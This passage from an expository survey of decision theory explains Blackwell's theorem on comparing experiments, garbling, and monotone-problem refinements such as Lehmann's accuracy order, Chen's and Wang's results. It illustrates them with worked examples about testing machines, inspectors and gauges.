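For prices r between 1/4 and 3/7, W(A) = 1/2 − 5r/6 and W(B) = 3/8 − r/2, which are equal at r = 3/8. Above 3/7, the buyer no longer buys after an unclear result, so W(A) becomes (1 − r)/4, which equals W(B) at r = 1/2. Test B is therefore better exactly when the price is between 3/8 and 1/2.

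At a low price, turning down a sound machine is the more expensive mistake. Test A never leads to it, but Test B fails one sound machine in four. At a price of 0.30, Test B saves the buyer 3/8 × 0.3 = 0.1125 on faulty machines and costs 1/8 × 0.7 = 0.0875 on sound ones, so it adds 0.025, while Test A adds 0.05. At a high price, buying a faulty machine is the more expensive mistake, and a buyer who insists on Test A's certificate never makes it. Between 3/8 and 1/2, the two mistakes cost similar amounts, and Test B does better because it gives useful evidence every time.

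Changing the prior can also reverse the ranking. If the price stays at 0.40 but the prior probability of a sound machine rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the buyer's expected payoff is 0.200 without a test, 0.253 with Test A and 0.230 with Test B. Sound machines are now more common, so Test B's false alarms more often lead the buyer to pass one up. At this price Test B is better only for priors between 0.40 and about 0.53, so two buyers with identical payoffs and slightly different priors may need different tests.

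The price r and the prior probability p of a sound machine affect the ranking only through the likelihood ratio at which the buyer starts to buy, (1 − p)r / (p(1 − r)). Test B is better when this threshold is between 3/5 and 1. At a price of 0.40, the threshold is 2/3 with an even prior, which is in that range, and 4/9 with a prior of 0.6, which is not. A buyer with an even prior also has a threshold of 4/9 at a price of about 0.31, and so would rank every test the same way as a buyer with a prior of 0.6 at a price of 0.40.

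### When two problems give the same ranking

Some changes to a problem leave the whole ranking unchanged. To find them all, we compare two problems that have the same prior and finite values, and in which a perfect test has positive value. We measure each experiment by its *share*, which is its value of information divided by that of a perfect test. Test B's share is 0.075/0.200 = 3/8 at a price of 0.40 and 0.025/0.150 = 1/6 at a price of 0.30.

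A lottery that gives the buyer a perfect test with probability 1/4 and no test otherwise has a share of 1/4 in every problem. It therefore ranks below Test B at a price of 0.40 and above it at 0.30. Whenever an experiment has different shares in two problems, a lottery that gives a perfect test with a probability between those shares ranks above the experiment in one problem and below it in the other. So two problems give the same ranking only if every experiment has the same share in both. Every experiment's value in one problem is then the same positive multiple α of its value in the other.

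This implies that D = V₂ − αV₁ is linear. For every experiment, the average of D over the posteriors equals D at the prior. For any two beliefs q and q′, consider an experiment that can produce both. Merging the two results that lead to them replaces q and q′ with a weighted average of the two and leaves the average of D unchanged. D at the merged belief must therefore equal the same weighted average of D(q) and D(q′). Azrieli and Lehrer use this merging argument to prove that their function v is unique up to a linear term.

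Two problems in which information has some value therefore rank all experiments alike exactly when

V₂(q) = αV₁(q) + a linear function of q, with α > 0.

Otherwise they rank some pair of experiments in opposite ways. If the priors differ, one can rescale the utilities in each state to rewrite one problem with the other's prior, and then apply the condition.

The condition is hard to meet. The buyer's value function has a corner at the price, and multiplying the function by a positive number or adding a linear function doesn't move that corner. Buyers who face different prices therefore always disagree about some pair of tests. For example, buyers at 0.30 and 0.32 both prefer Test A to Test B, but they disagree about whether a weak test is better than a one per cent chance of a perfect test. The weak test moves the belief from 1/2 to either 0.31 or 0.69, which adds nothing at 0.30 and 0.005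 at 0.32. The chance of a perfect test adds about 0.0015 at either price, so the buyer at 0.30 prefers it and the buyer at 0.32 prefers the weak test.

### Garbling

All these buyers agree on how to rank some pairs of experiments. Suppose the inspector runs Test A and a clerk records the result on a card, writing "good" for a certificate, "bad" for a fault, and one or the other by coin toss if the result is unclear. No buyer could prefer seeing only the card to seeing the original result, because buyers who have the result can apply the clerk's rule themselves.

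The clerk's rule is a table with a row for each result and a column for each card. Its entry M(t | s) is the probability of writing t after seeing s, so each row adds up to 1. An experiment F is a *garbling* of E if there is a table M of this sort, the same in every state, such that

F(t | θ) = Σ_s E(s | θ) M(t | s)

In matrix notation this is F = EM. With the results of Test A in the order fault found, unclear, certified, and the cards in the order good, bad, the product is:

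```
            Test A             Clerk            Card
sound   [  0   1/2  1/2 ]   [  0    1  ]   [ 3/4  1/4 ]
faulty  [ 1/3  2/3   0  ] × [ 1/2  1/2 ] = [ 1/3  2/3 ]
                            [  1    0  ]
```

The top left entry of the card's table is 0 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4. The entry below it is 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1/2 + 0 × 1 = 1/3.

The card is nearly the same as Test B, which also passes 3/4 of sound machines but only 1/4 of faulty ones. No clerk can reproduce Test B exactly from the results of Test A. To write "good" for 3/4 of sound machines, the clerk must write it after at least half of the unclear results, even if every certified machine gets a good card. But 2/3 of faulty machines give unclear results, so at least 1/3 of faulty machines would also get good cards, more than the 1/4 that Test B passes. A clerk also cannot turn Test B into Test A. Both results of Test B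 occur with faulty machines, so a clerk who ever wrote "certified" would sometimes certify a faulty machine, which Test A never does. Therefore, neither test is a garbling of the other.

Whether F is a garbling of E depends only on the two experiments' probability tables, not on how the results were produced. Liang warns that someone who has seen E may still learn something from F, even if F is a garbling of E. Suppose an independent inspector runs a test with the same table as the clerk's card. After an unclear result from Test A, the buyer's belief is 3/7. A "bad" from the inspector lowers it to about 0.22, so the buyer no longer buys at a price of 0.40. The clerk's card could not change the buyer's belief, because it adds only a coin toss to what the buyer already knows. The Blackwell order compares having E alone with having F alone.

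### Blackwell's theorem

The theorem is that E is at least as valuable as F in every decision problem exactly when F is a garbling of E.

One direction follows from the argument about the clerk. If F = EM, a person who sees the result s of E can draw a signal t with probabilities M(t | s) and then follow the best plan for F as if t had come from F. In every state, t has the same probability as it would under F, so this person takes each action with the same probability as someone who sees F and follows that plan. Their expected utilities are therefore equal, and the best plan for E does at least as well. The argument doesn't depend on the prior or the utilities, so it holds for all of them.

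The other direction is harder, because it has to find a garbling from facts about values alone. Liang gives a short proof, due to de Oliveira, that looks at what a person can do with each experiment. A plan assigns an action to each signal, possibly at random, and so determines the probability of each action in each state:

d(a | θ) = Σ_s E(s | θ) α(a | s)

where α(a | s) is the probability of taking action a after signal s. Call the set of all such tables d the *achievable set* of E. This formula has the same form as the one for garbling. If the actions are to announce one of F's signals, the achievable set of E consists of exactly the garblings of E that use those signals.

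Someone who sees F can achieve F's own table by announcing whatever signal arrives. If F is not a garbling of E, this table lies outside the achievable set of E. That set is closed and bounded, and it is convex because a person can toss a coin to choose between two plans. A hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat plane in any number of dimensions, can always separate such a set from a point outside it. So there are numbers v(t, θ) such that

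Σ v(t, θ) d(t | θ) < Σ v(t, θ) F(t | θ)

for every d in the achievable set of E, where the sums run over all signals and states. Now use the numbers v as utilities and make the states equally likely. Both sides become expected utilities, up to a common factor, and F is worth more than E in this problem. So if F is not a garbling of E, there is a decision problem in which E is worse.

With two states and two announcements, "pass" and "fail", the achievable sets can be plotted with the probability x of passing a faulty machine on the horizontal axis and the probability y of passing a sound machine on the vertical axis. Test B achieves the point x = 1/4, y = 3/4. Every plan with Test A satisfies y ≤ 1/2 + 3x/4, so at x = 1/4 it passes at most 69 per cent of sound machines. The quantity y − 3x/4 is at most 1/2 with Test A and is 9/16 with Test B. A buyer with an even prior maximizes this quantity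 if the loss on a faulty machine is 3/4 of the gain on a sound one, which happens at a price of 3/7. Test B's lead is greatest at that price, where Test B is worth 0.161 and Test A 0.143. In the 1953 paper, Blackwell noted that with two states the comparison can be expressed in terms of the two kinds of error, here refusing a sound machine and buying a faulty one.

If E is at least as useful as F in every decision problem, a single garbling of E imitates F in all of them. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) shows this with a game in which one player sets the payoffs and an opponent garbles E to imitate F. One player's gain is the other's loss, so if the opponent can find a garbling that does at least as well as F for any given payoffs, then some single garbling does at least as well as F for all payoffs. That garbling must equal F. If it gave some signal too little probability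 in some state, the first player could reward only announcing that signal in that state, and F would do better.

### Testing for garbling in practice

For finite tables, a computer can look for M by solving linear equations, requiring that M's entries are not negative and its rows add up to 1. Under the same conditions, it can instead search for the M that brings EM as close as possible to F. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online lecture with computer code, uses this search. It starts with a test that has three results, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in one state and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in the other. The search finds an M that turns this test's table into Test B's, with an error of about 0.000000005. In the reverse direction the smallest error is 0.144, so no garbling turns Test B into the three-result test.

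With two states there is also a method that needs no search. Blackwell proved in 1951 that E ranks above F if the average of max(q − r, 0) over the posteriors is at least as high under E as under F at every r from 0 to 1. This average is the value of the test to a buyer who faces the price r. So if E is worth at least as much as F to such a buyer at every price, it is worth at least as much to anyone who faces the same two states, however complicated their decisions.

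Comparing two tests E and F at E's posteriors is enough to determine whether E is worth at least as much as F at every price. A test's value falls in a straight line as the price rises, except at the test's own posteriors, after which it falls more slowly. Between two neighbouring posteriors of E, E's value is therefore a straight line and F's can only bend upwards, so E's lead over F is smallest at one of the ends. Test A's only posterior other than 0 and 1 is 3/7, and at that price Test A is worth less than Test B. At 1/4, a posterior of Test B, Test B is worth 0.250 and Test A is worth 0.292. Each test is worth more than the other at some price, so the Blackwell order does not rank them.

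If no garbling of E reproduces F exactly, the closest one still shows how much more F can be worth. Wang uses a result from Lucien Le Cam in 1964 that if all utilities lie between 0 and 1, the most that F can gain over E in any problem equals the smallest error with which a garbling of E can reproduce F. The error is the largest difference, over all states and sets of signals, between the probability under the garbling and the probability under F. The best garbling of Test A to imitate Test B passes about 71 per cent of sound machines and 29 per cent of faulty ones, and each figure differs from Test B's by 1/28, or about 0.036. A person with Test A therefore never loses more than 0.036 in expected utility by not having Test B, whatever the decision.

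Signals on a continuous scale are harder to rank. If a reading equals the state plus normally distributed noise, a reading with less noise always ranks higher, because anyone can reproduce the noisier reading by adding noise to it. With other kinds of noise, a reading with smaller errors can be less informative. Suppose the state is 0 or 2. A gauge that is always off by 1, up or down at random, shows 1 half the time in either state, and that reading doesn't distinguish them. A gauge that is always off by 2 shows −2 or 2 in one state and 0 or 4 in the other, so it always reveals the state.

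### The intersection of all the rankings

Each decision problem gives a complete ranking of experiments, and Azrieli and Lehrer show that the Blackwell order is the intersection of these rankings. Experiment E ranks at least as high as experiment F in the Blackwell order exactly when it does so in every decision problem. If even one problem favours F, then F ranks above E if every other problem ranks F at least as high, and otherwise the Blackwell order does not rank the pair. Unsurprisingly, the order ranks few pairs, since there are infinitely many problems and most are unlike any that people would face.

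How few pairs of experiments the Blackwell order ranks depends on the number of states. With two states and two results, it can rank most pairs. Suppose two tests are drawn at random from those that pass sound machines more often than faulty ones, with all such pairs of pass rates equally likely. If a test passes a share y of sound machines and x of faulty ones, its garblings make up a share y − x of all these tests, which is 1/3 on average. The second test is therefore a garbling of the first with probability 1/3, and the first is a garbling of the second with the same probability, so the Blackwell order ranks two pairs out of three.

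With three states, the garbling order ranks almost no pairs of experiments. Suppose a machine may be sound, have a minor fault or have a major one, each with probability 1/3. A careful inspector passes 90 per cent of sound machines, 50 per cent of those with a minor fault and 10 per cent of those with a major one. A careless inspector passes 80, 50 and 20 per cent, which is a garbling of the careful inspector's test. If the careless inspector's middle figure rises to 51 per cent, his test is no longer a garbling of the careful inspector's. Garbling a test with two results can shrink the gaps between its pass rates, but it keeps them in the same proportion. The careful inspector's two gaps are equal, so the careless inspector's would have to be equal too.

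The theorem then guarantees a decision problem in which the careless inspector is better. One such problem is a bet that pays 2 if the fault is minor and loses 1 otherwise. The careful inspector's results are useless for this bet, because the probability of a minor fault stays at 1/3 after a pass or a fail. The careless inspector's pass raises it to 0.338, so the bet is worth taking after a pass, and the option to bet has an expected value of 0.007 before the inspection. Hardly anyone would choose an inspector for this reason, but the Blackwell order counts this bet as much as any other problem, so it leaves the two inspectors unranked.

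### Accounting standards

An accounting standard determines what a firm reports about itself, so we can treat it as an experiment and the reports' readers as decision makers. In 1973 the accounting theorist Joel Demski asked whether ranking standards by informativeness alone could identify the best one for everybody. According to the lecture notes *Unraveling* (2015), Blackwell's theorem implies that it cannot. For example, one system may report good news precisely and another bad news, and which is better depends on the reader's decision.

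The fault-finder and the certifier, the two simple tests the cautious buyer compared, have this pattern. It also arises when the choice is about a company's shares instead of a machine. A shareholder who will sell only on bad news is like the buyer at 0.4, who gains only from the fault-finder. Someone who owns no shares and will buy only on good news is like the buyer at 0.6, who gains only from the certifier.

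A report that contained both kinds of news would serve both investors. When reports have no noise, one ranks above another in the Blackwell order if it is *finer*, meaning that a reader could work out the other report from it. In *What Is Better Accounting?*, Sunder reads Demski as arguing that no standard is likely to be finer than all its rivals, except George Sorter's proposal to report the underlying events and let readers summarise them. Every practical standard condenses the events, and the Blackwell order usually does not rank two standards that leave out different details.

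Demski's result concerns rankings that hold for every possible reader, so a regulator can still choose a standard for particular readers by weighting their interests, or let people vote. In *On the Possibility of Socially-Accepted Accounting Standards*, Magee, Bertomeu and Schneider (2016) study votes by parties who already know the value of their own asset. A standard is stable if enough voters prefer it to any alternative. If voters may propose anything, no standard is stable, however large the required majority. If standards must sort news in order from bad to good, there is a majority rule under which full disclosure is the only stable standard. For many common distributions of values, the required majority is about 63 per cent. These voters disagree because they are protecting the price of what they own, which differs from the source of disagreement Demski described, but in both cases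 agreement depends on limiting what is allowed.

### Choosing the test after the problem is known

A firm with access to a credit bureau, an industry report and a technical audit can consult whichever one suits the decision at hand. Wang asks when access to a set of sources is at least as good as some other experiment in every decision problem, if the chooser learns the problem first and then consults only one source.

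Wang's example has three equally likely states. We can think of them as the earlier machine having a single fault in the engine, the gearbox or the pump. The owner can call the engine mechanic or the pump mechanic, each of whom checks only that part. An agency tosses a coin to choose which of the two to send, and says which one it sent. The table gives the values when the owner earns 1 for answering a question correctly and 0 otherwise.

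| Question | Engine mechanic | Pump mechanic | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the fault in the engine? | 1 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Is the fault in the pump? | 2/3 | 1 | 5/6 |

Neither mechanic ranks above the agency in the Blackwell order, because each is worse than the agency for one question. But an owner who can choose between the mechanics after hearing the question does at least as well as with the agency, because the agency's value for any question is the average of the two mechanics' values, and the better mechanic's value is at least that high.

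The same reasoning covers any experiment that is a garbling of some lottery between two sources, provided the chooser learns which source the lottery picked. Wang's theorem is that access to two sources is at least as good as an experiment F in every problem if and only if F is such a garbling, with a lottery probability that does not depend on the problem. If F is not such a garbling, then each lottery does worse than F in some problem. A suitable bundle of a few of these problems, all decided with the same signal, is a single problem in which every lottery does worse than F. This includes the lotteries that always pick one particular source, so F is better than either source alone in that problem. For larger sets of sources, one set is at least as good as another exactly when every lottery over the other set is a garbling of some lottery over the first.

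The machine buyer's problem shows why bundles matter. Suppose a more detailed version of Test A grades its unclear results as "fair" or "doubtful". A sound machine gets each grade with probability 1/4. A faulty one is graded fair with probability 1/4 and doubtful with probability 5/12. Merging the two grades gives back Test A. Counting "certified" and "fair" as a pass, and the other two results as a fail, gives Test B. The detailed test therefore ranks above both. But at every price it is worth the same as the better of the two, so someone buying one machine who can choose either Test A or Test B gains nothing from the detailed test.

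Suppose the buyer now considers two machines, priced at 0.30 and 0.40, that are either both sound or both faulty. Compared with no test, Test A adds 0.117, Test B adds 0.100 and the detailed test adds 0.125. Test A is better for the cheaper machine and Test B for the more expensive one, but the buyer can commission only one of them. By Wang's theorem, therefore, no lottery between Tests A and B can be garbled into the detailed test. The theorem can fail if such bundles are ruled out, and Wang shows that it does fail for single monotone problems, in which higher states favour higher actions.

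## Classes of decision problems that agree on more pairs

The Blackwell order failed to rank the careful inspector above the careless one because of a single odd bet, that the machine has a minor fault. If nobody will ever face such a bet, it makes sense to drop it and ask whether the remaining problems agree. Dropping problems can only remove disagreements, so the smaller class ranks at least as many pairs of experiments. Conversely, Athey and Levin (2001) note in *The Value of Information in Monotone Decision Problems* that adding priors or payoff functions to a family of decision makers makes the order on signals more restrictive. However, a ranking based on a smaller class is no guide for problems outside it.

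### Monotone problems

The class that economists and statisticians have studied most is *monotone* problems, in which states are ordered from worst to best and actions from low to high. In a monotone problem, a higher action that beats a lower one in some state also beats it in every better state, and one that ties with a lower action in some state does at least as well as that action in every better state. This property is also called *single crossing*, because the advantage of the higher action changes sign at most once, from negative to positive. A firm choosing how much to invest faces a monotone problem, because a large plant that earns more than a small one when demand is moderate also earns more when demand is high. The bet on a minor fault is not monotone, because betting beats not betting when the fault is minor but not when the machine is sound.

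With only two states, every decision problem is monotone once its actions are suitably ordered, so restricting attention to monotone problems excludes none. Cheng and Kim (2026), in *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures*, note that the order for monotone problems is then the same as Blackwell's. Tests A and B therefore remain unranked. The restriction allows more pairs to be ranked only when there are at least three states.

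The signals need an order too. An experiment E has the *monotone likelihood ratio property* if higher signals are relatively more likely in better states. For any signals s < s′ and states θ < θ′,

E(s | θ) E(s′ | θ′) ≥ E(s | θ′) E(s′ | θ).

The odds that the careful inspector passes a machine are 1 to 9 if it has a major fault, 1 to 1 if it has a minor fault and 9 to 1 if it is sound, so this test has the property. In a monotone problem, someone who observes such an experiment never needs to choose a lower action when the signal is higher.

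Whether an experiment has the property depends on how the problem orders the states. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2022), in *Comparison of Experiments in Monotone Problems*, give the example of a firm whose profits are highest under a centrist parliament, lower under a right-wing one and lowest under a left-wing one. An opinion poll that measures how far voters lean left or right lacks the property for this firm, because the firm's best state is in the middle of the poll's scale. The paper proves that, with three states, a two-signal experiment that lacks the property ranks above another in all problems of this kind only if it also ranks above it in the Blackwell order.

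### Lehmann's accuracy condition

Lehmann (1988), in *Comparing Location Experiments*, argued that requiring one experiment to dominate another in all decision problems is too strict a way to compare them. He mainly studied experiments whose reading equals the state plus random error, such as measuring the wear on a shaft with a gauge.

Let H_E(x | θ) be the probability that E gives a reading of at most x in state θ, and define H_F in the same way. For each reading y of F, find the reading x of E that has the same rank in state θ, so that

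H_E(x | θ) = H_F(y | θ).

E is *more accurate* than F if, for every y, this x never falls as θ rises.

Suppose one gauge's error is uniformly distributed between −0.5 and 0.5 mm and another's between −0.75 and 0.75 mm, so their spreads are 1 and 1.5 mm. If the true value is θ, a reading x on the narrow gauge has the same rank as a reading y on the wide gauge when (x − θ)/1 = (y − θ)/1.5, which gives x = 2y/3 + θ/3. For fixed y, x rises with θ, so the narrow gauge is more accurate. Swapping the gauges gives x = 1.5y − 0.5θ, which falls with θ, so the wide gauge is not more accurate. The same calculation for any two spreads shows that the gauge with the smaller spread is more accurate.

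A choice between two actions shows why the condition matters. Suppose the owner should replace a shaft worn by 3 mm or more and keep one worn by 2.5 mm or less. With the wide gauge, the owner replaces the shaft if the reading is above 2.5 mm. The narrow gauge's reading of equal rank is 2.5 mm if the wear is 2.5 mm and 2.67 mm if the wear is 3 mm, so an owner with the narrow gauge can use any cutoff in between, such as 2.6 mm. For shafts that should be replaced, this cutoff is below the reading of equal rank, so the owner replaces them at least as often as with the wide gauge. For shafts that should be kept, it is above that reading, so the owner replaces them no more often. At a wear of 3 mm, the chance of replacement rises from 83 to 90 per cent, and at 2.5 mm it falls from 50 to 40 per cent. The owner does at least as well in every state, and so under every prior.

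To check the ranking by direct calculation, suppose the wear is equally likely to be any of the ten values 0.5, 1, 1.5, ..., 5 mm, and the owner earns 1 for correctly answering a question about it. The table gives the value of gauges with three different spreads.

| Question | Spread 1 | Spread 1.5 | Spread 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the wear above 2.5 mm? | 0.950 | 0.933 | 0.900 |
| Is the wear a whole number of millimetres? | 0.550 | 0.667 | 0.550 |

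The first question is a monotone problem, and a gauge's value falls as its spread grows. In the second, a reading from the narrowest gauge usually leaves two neighbouring values of the wear, one of which is a whole number, so the owner can only guess. With a spread of 1.5, a reading usually leaves three neighbouring values. Two of them are either both whole numbers or both not, so the owner can be right two times in three. No garbling of the narrowest gauge can therefore reproduce the gauge with a spread of 1.5. The reverse is also impossible, because the narrowest gauge is worth more in the first question, so the Blackwell order does not rank the two gauges. It does rank spreads of 1 and 2, because moving the narrow gauge's reading up or down by 0.5 at the toss of a coin gives the readings of a gauge with a spread of 2. Lehmann objected to comparing experiments over all problems because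 that includes problems like the second question, which an owner seems to have little reason to ask.

For readings of this kind, Lehmann's condition amounts to comparing how concentrated the errors are. Di Tillio and colleagues express it as a higher density at every quantile, which makes it possible to compare different types of error. An error spread evenly over a range of 2.5 has density 0.40 throughout, while a normal error with standard deviation 1 has a density of at most 0.399, so the evenly spread error is better in every monotone problem. A normal error never ranks above an evenly spread one, however small its standard deviation, because the normal density falls to zero in the tails.

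### Wider and narrower classes of monotone problems

Lehmann used a class of decision problems that the statisticians Samuel Karlin and Herman Rubin had described in 1956, in which each state has a correct action, better states have higher correct actions, and the payoff falls as the chosen action moves away from the correct one. In 2000 the economist Nicola Persico extended the comparison to single-crossing payoffs. Athey and Levin explain that he also worked out when accuracy has a higher marginal value under one payoff function than under another, which helps to predict who will pay for better information. They build on this to show that a monopolist demands less information about marginal cost than a social planner. If demand for the product is linear, a signal about cost is worth exactly half as much to the monopolist, because its output responds half as much to a change in expected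 cost.

Athey and Levin also give a separate order for each class of payoffs, with the prior held fixed. They rank each experiment's results from least to most favourable, take a top share, such as the top half or tenth, and pool the beliefs those results lead to. One experiment is better for the whole class if its pooled belief is at least as favourable for every share. What counts as favourable depends on the class. If the extra return from a higher action never falls as the state improves, one belief is more favourable than another when, for every state, it gives at least as much probability to that state or a better one. With the three conditions of the machine equally likely, the pooled belief from the top half of the careful inspector's results gives probability 0.60 to a sound machine and 0.93 to one without a major fault. For the careless inspector, the figures are 0.53 and 0.87.

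This class is narrower than the single-crossing one, so it can rank more pairs. Suppose a lenient inspector passes 80 per cent of sound machines, 65 per cent of those with a minor fault and 20 per cent of those with a major one. At the same prior, the careful inspector is better whenever the extra return from buying never falls as the state improves. But a dealer who repairs machines might earn 2 on a machine with a minor fault and 0.1 on a sound one, and lose 1 on a machine with a major fault. This problem is single-crossing because buying beats refusing in both better states. The dealer expects to earn 0.367 with the careful inspector and 0.393 with the lenient one, so Lehmann's order does not rank the two inspectors.

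The prior has to be fixed for the narrower class but not for single-crossing problems. Rescaling the utilities in each state by a positive number can offset a change of prior, as it did for the optimist. This never changes which of two actions is better in a state, so a single-crossing problem remains single-crossing. But it can turn an extra return that rises with the state into one that falls, which takes the problem out of the narrower class.

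Quah and Strulovici, in *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order*, widen the class instead. In their example, a firm chooses its plant's capacity before it knows demand. Suppose the price is 1 and each unit of capacity costs 0.2. Producing a unit costs 0.1 if demand is 4 and 0.75 if demand is 10. The best capacity equals demand, so it rises with the state. Yet a capacity of 14 earns more than a capacity of 1 when demand is 4 (0.8 against 0.7) and less when demand is 10 (−0.3 against 0.05), which violates single crossing. Under *interval dominance*, a comparison counts only if no action between the two is better than the higher one. When demand is 4, the best capacity between 1 and 14 is 4, so this reversal doesn't count. Quah and Strulovici prove that Lehmann's result holds for the wider class, which includes both his original problems and all single-crossing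 ones.

In these papers, an action is a single number. *Comparing information in general monotone decision problems* (Kim, 2023) allows it to be a list, such as a seller's menu of quantities and prices for a buyer whose taste is unknown. One menu counts as higher than another if it offers every type of buyer a smaller quantity. A seller who expects a keen buyer will choose a higher menu, because offering less to the less keen types lets the seller charge the keen type more.

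Kim also explains Lehmann's condition in terms of noise. In a *monotone quasi-garbling*, the noise may depend on the state, but it must tend to raise the signal more in worse states than in better ones. If an experiment has the monotone likelihood ratio property, it ranks above another in Lehmann's order exactly when the other is a monotone quasi-garbling of it. For example, a clerk who knows each machine's true condition could reproduce the careless inspector's test by altering the careful inspector's reports.

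| Condition | Careful inspector passes | Clerk's change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90% | turns 1 pass in 9 into a fail | 80% |
| Minor fault | 50% | turns 1 fail in 50 into a pass | 51% |
| Major fault | 10% | turns 1 fail in 9 into a pass | 20% |

Each of the clerk's changes weakens the link between good machines and good reports, so Lehmann's order ranks the careful inspector first, and everyone with a monotone decision problem should agree. Someone betting on a minor fault may disagree, because the changes add a little information about that state.

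Some complete rankings respect Lehmann's order even though the decision problems that produce them are not obviously monotone. One is the forecaster's ranking of experiments by the expected fall in entropy. Cheng and Kim prove that when Lehmann's order ranks two experiments, the more accurate one reduces entropy by at least as much in expectation.

### Problems with two actions

*Experiments in the Linear Convex Order* (Chen, 2025) drops the order on signals and considers only problems with two actions. Its *Linear-Blackwell order* ranks one experiment above another exactly when the first is at least as good in every such problem. This order does not rank the careful inspector above the careless one, because the careless one does better in the bet on a minor fault, which has two actions. It does rank some pairs that the Blackwell order leaves unranked.

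Suppose a machine has a fault that is equally likely to be in the engine, the gearbox or the pump. A scanner identifies the faulty part half the time and otherwise shows nothing. A mechanic always rules out one part, picked at random from the two sound ones. If the owner has to say whether the fault is in the engine, she can answer correctly with probability 5/6 using the scanner and 2/3 using the mechanic.

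The scanner is at least as good in every other two-action problem too. For each state, multiply its prior probability by the advantage of one action over the other, and call the three products a, b and c. In a two-action problem, an experiment's value is a constant plus half the sum, over its signals, of the absolute value of the expected advantage. That sum is half of the left side below for the scanner and half of the right side for the mechanic:

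|a| + |b| + |c| + |a + b + c| ≥ |a + b| + |b + c| + |c + a|

This is Hlawka's inequality, which is true for all numbers.

With three actions, the order can reverse. Suppose the owner must lend one of the three parts to a neighbour and loses 1 if it is the faulty one. The mechanic's report always prevents this loss, but an owner with the scanner incurs it with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The Blackwell order therefore does not rank the scanner above the mechanic.

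Chen's other order, the *Posterior-Mean order*, applies when the states are ordered. It ranks one experiment above another if the first spreads out the posterior mean of the state more under every prior. Equivalently, the first experiment is at least as good in every two-action problem with single crossing. The order matches Lehmann's when both experiments have the monotone likelihood ratio property, but it doesn't require that property.

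Chen's results extend beyond two-action problems to any problem whose value function is a sum of value functions from two-action problems. A problem qualifies if its actions can be ordered so that, at every belief, expected utility rises up to the best action and falls after it. The valuer's problem of estimating a number under quadratic loss qualifies. The owner's choice of which part to lend does not, and neither does choosing which of three parts to repair. In both cases, each of three actions is best at some beliefs near the same belief, and no sum of value functions from two-action problems has that shape.

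### Families of experiments with a complete ranking

One can also restrict the experiments and keep every decision problem. The Blackwell order ranks by accuracy all tests that have two results and are right equally often in both states. Test B, which is right 75 per cent of the time, is one such test. Reversing 30 per cent of its results at random imitates a test that is right 60 per cent of the time, since 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.6. The ranking also follows from the posteriors. Di Tillio and colleagues note that a two-signal test ranks above any experiment whose posteriors all lie on the segment between the test's two posteriors. At an even prior, Test B's posteriors are 0.25 and 0.75, and those of the weaker test are 0.4 and 0.6. The segments for any two symmetric tests have the same midpoint, so one always contains the other.

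Readings with normally distributed errors can also be completely ranked by variance, because adding noise to a more precise reading can turn it into a less precise one. For a valuer whose prior is normal with variance 1, readings with error variances of 1 and 4 are worth 0.5 and 0.2 under quadratic loss, and every other valuer also values the first at least as highly as the second.

Describing each experiment by one number is not enough to guarantee a complete ranking. Gauges with evenly spread errors differ only in their spread, but the Blackwell order does not rank them all, because adding independent noise to an evenly spread error does not generally produce another evenly spread error. If the problems are also restricted to monotone ones, these gauges can be completely ranked by spread. With normal errors, no restriction on problems is needed, but the ranking is only as reliable as the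 assumption that the errors are normal. These families do not help compare Test A and Test B, because Test A is not symmetric.

### Monotone problems and sets of sources

Agreement over monotone problems is weaker than agreement over all problems in another way. Wang's theorem states that, for unrestricted problems, if access to two sources is always at least as good as a third experiment, then some lottery between the two can be garbled into the third. The corresponding claim for monotone problems would be that some lottery between the two sources ranks above the third experiment in Lehmann's order.

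A lottery between two tests can destroy the order on signals, even when each test has the monotone likelihood ratio property. Suppose one inspector passes 20, 50 and 80 per cent of machines in the worst, middle and best conditions, and another passes 10, 60 and 90 per cent. Each test has the property, but a pass from the second inspector is 0.5, 1.2 and 1.125 times as likely as a pass from the first in the three conditions. Because this ratio rises and then falls, the two passes have no consistent order, so the lottery's signals cannot all be ordered.

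Wang's counterexample shows that the claim can fail even without this difficulty. Suppose machines come in four equally likely grades and three inspectors pass the following percentages.

| Grade | Inspector 1 | Inspector 2 | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Second | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Third | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Best | 90 | 80 | 80 |

In every monotone problem, Inspector 1 or Inspector 2 is at least as good as the generalist. Suppose someone would take a higher action after the generalist's pass than after a fail. If they follow the same plan with Inspector 1, the only change is that they take the higher action more often for the two better grades. If the higher action is at least as good as the lower one for the third grade, single crossing implies that it is at least as good for the best grade too, so Inspector 1 is at least as good as the generalist. If the higher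 action is worse for the third grade, it is also worse for the two lower grades. Inspector 2 is then at least as good as the generalist, because the same plan with Inspector 2 only reduces how often the person takes the higher action for those two grades.

No lottery between the two inspectors does as well as the generalist in every one of these problems. In the two problems below, refusing yields 0 and the payoffs from buying are listed from the worst grade to the best.

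| Payoffs from buying | Inspector 1 | Inspector 2 | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6, 6, 1, 1 | 0.725 | 0.500 | 0.650 |
| −1, −1, −6, 6 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.150 |

The lottery must pick Inspector 1 with probability at least 2/3 to match the generalist in the first problem, and at most 1/3 to match the generalist in the second.

Wang proves that the claim would still fail if Lehmann's order were replaced with any other pairwise comparison of experiments. The claim holds if one source must serve a bundle of monotone problems, provided that the signals of the sources in each set have a common order. In an equal mix of the two problems above, each inspector is worth 0.3625 and the generalist 0.40. The right comparison therefore depends on whether a firm can use a different specialist for each decision or must sign a contract with one.

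### Orders with two descriptions

Blackwell's theorem describes the same order on experiments in two ways. E ranks above F if E is at least as valuable in every decision problem, or equivalently if adding noise turns E into F. The second condition also means that further information can turn the posteriors of F into those of E. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling*, ask which other orders have both kinds of description and call them *Blackwell-consistent*.

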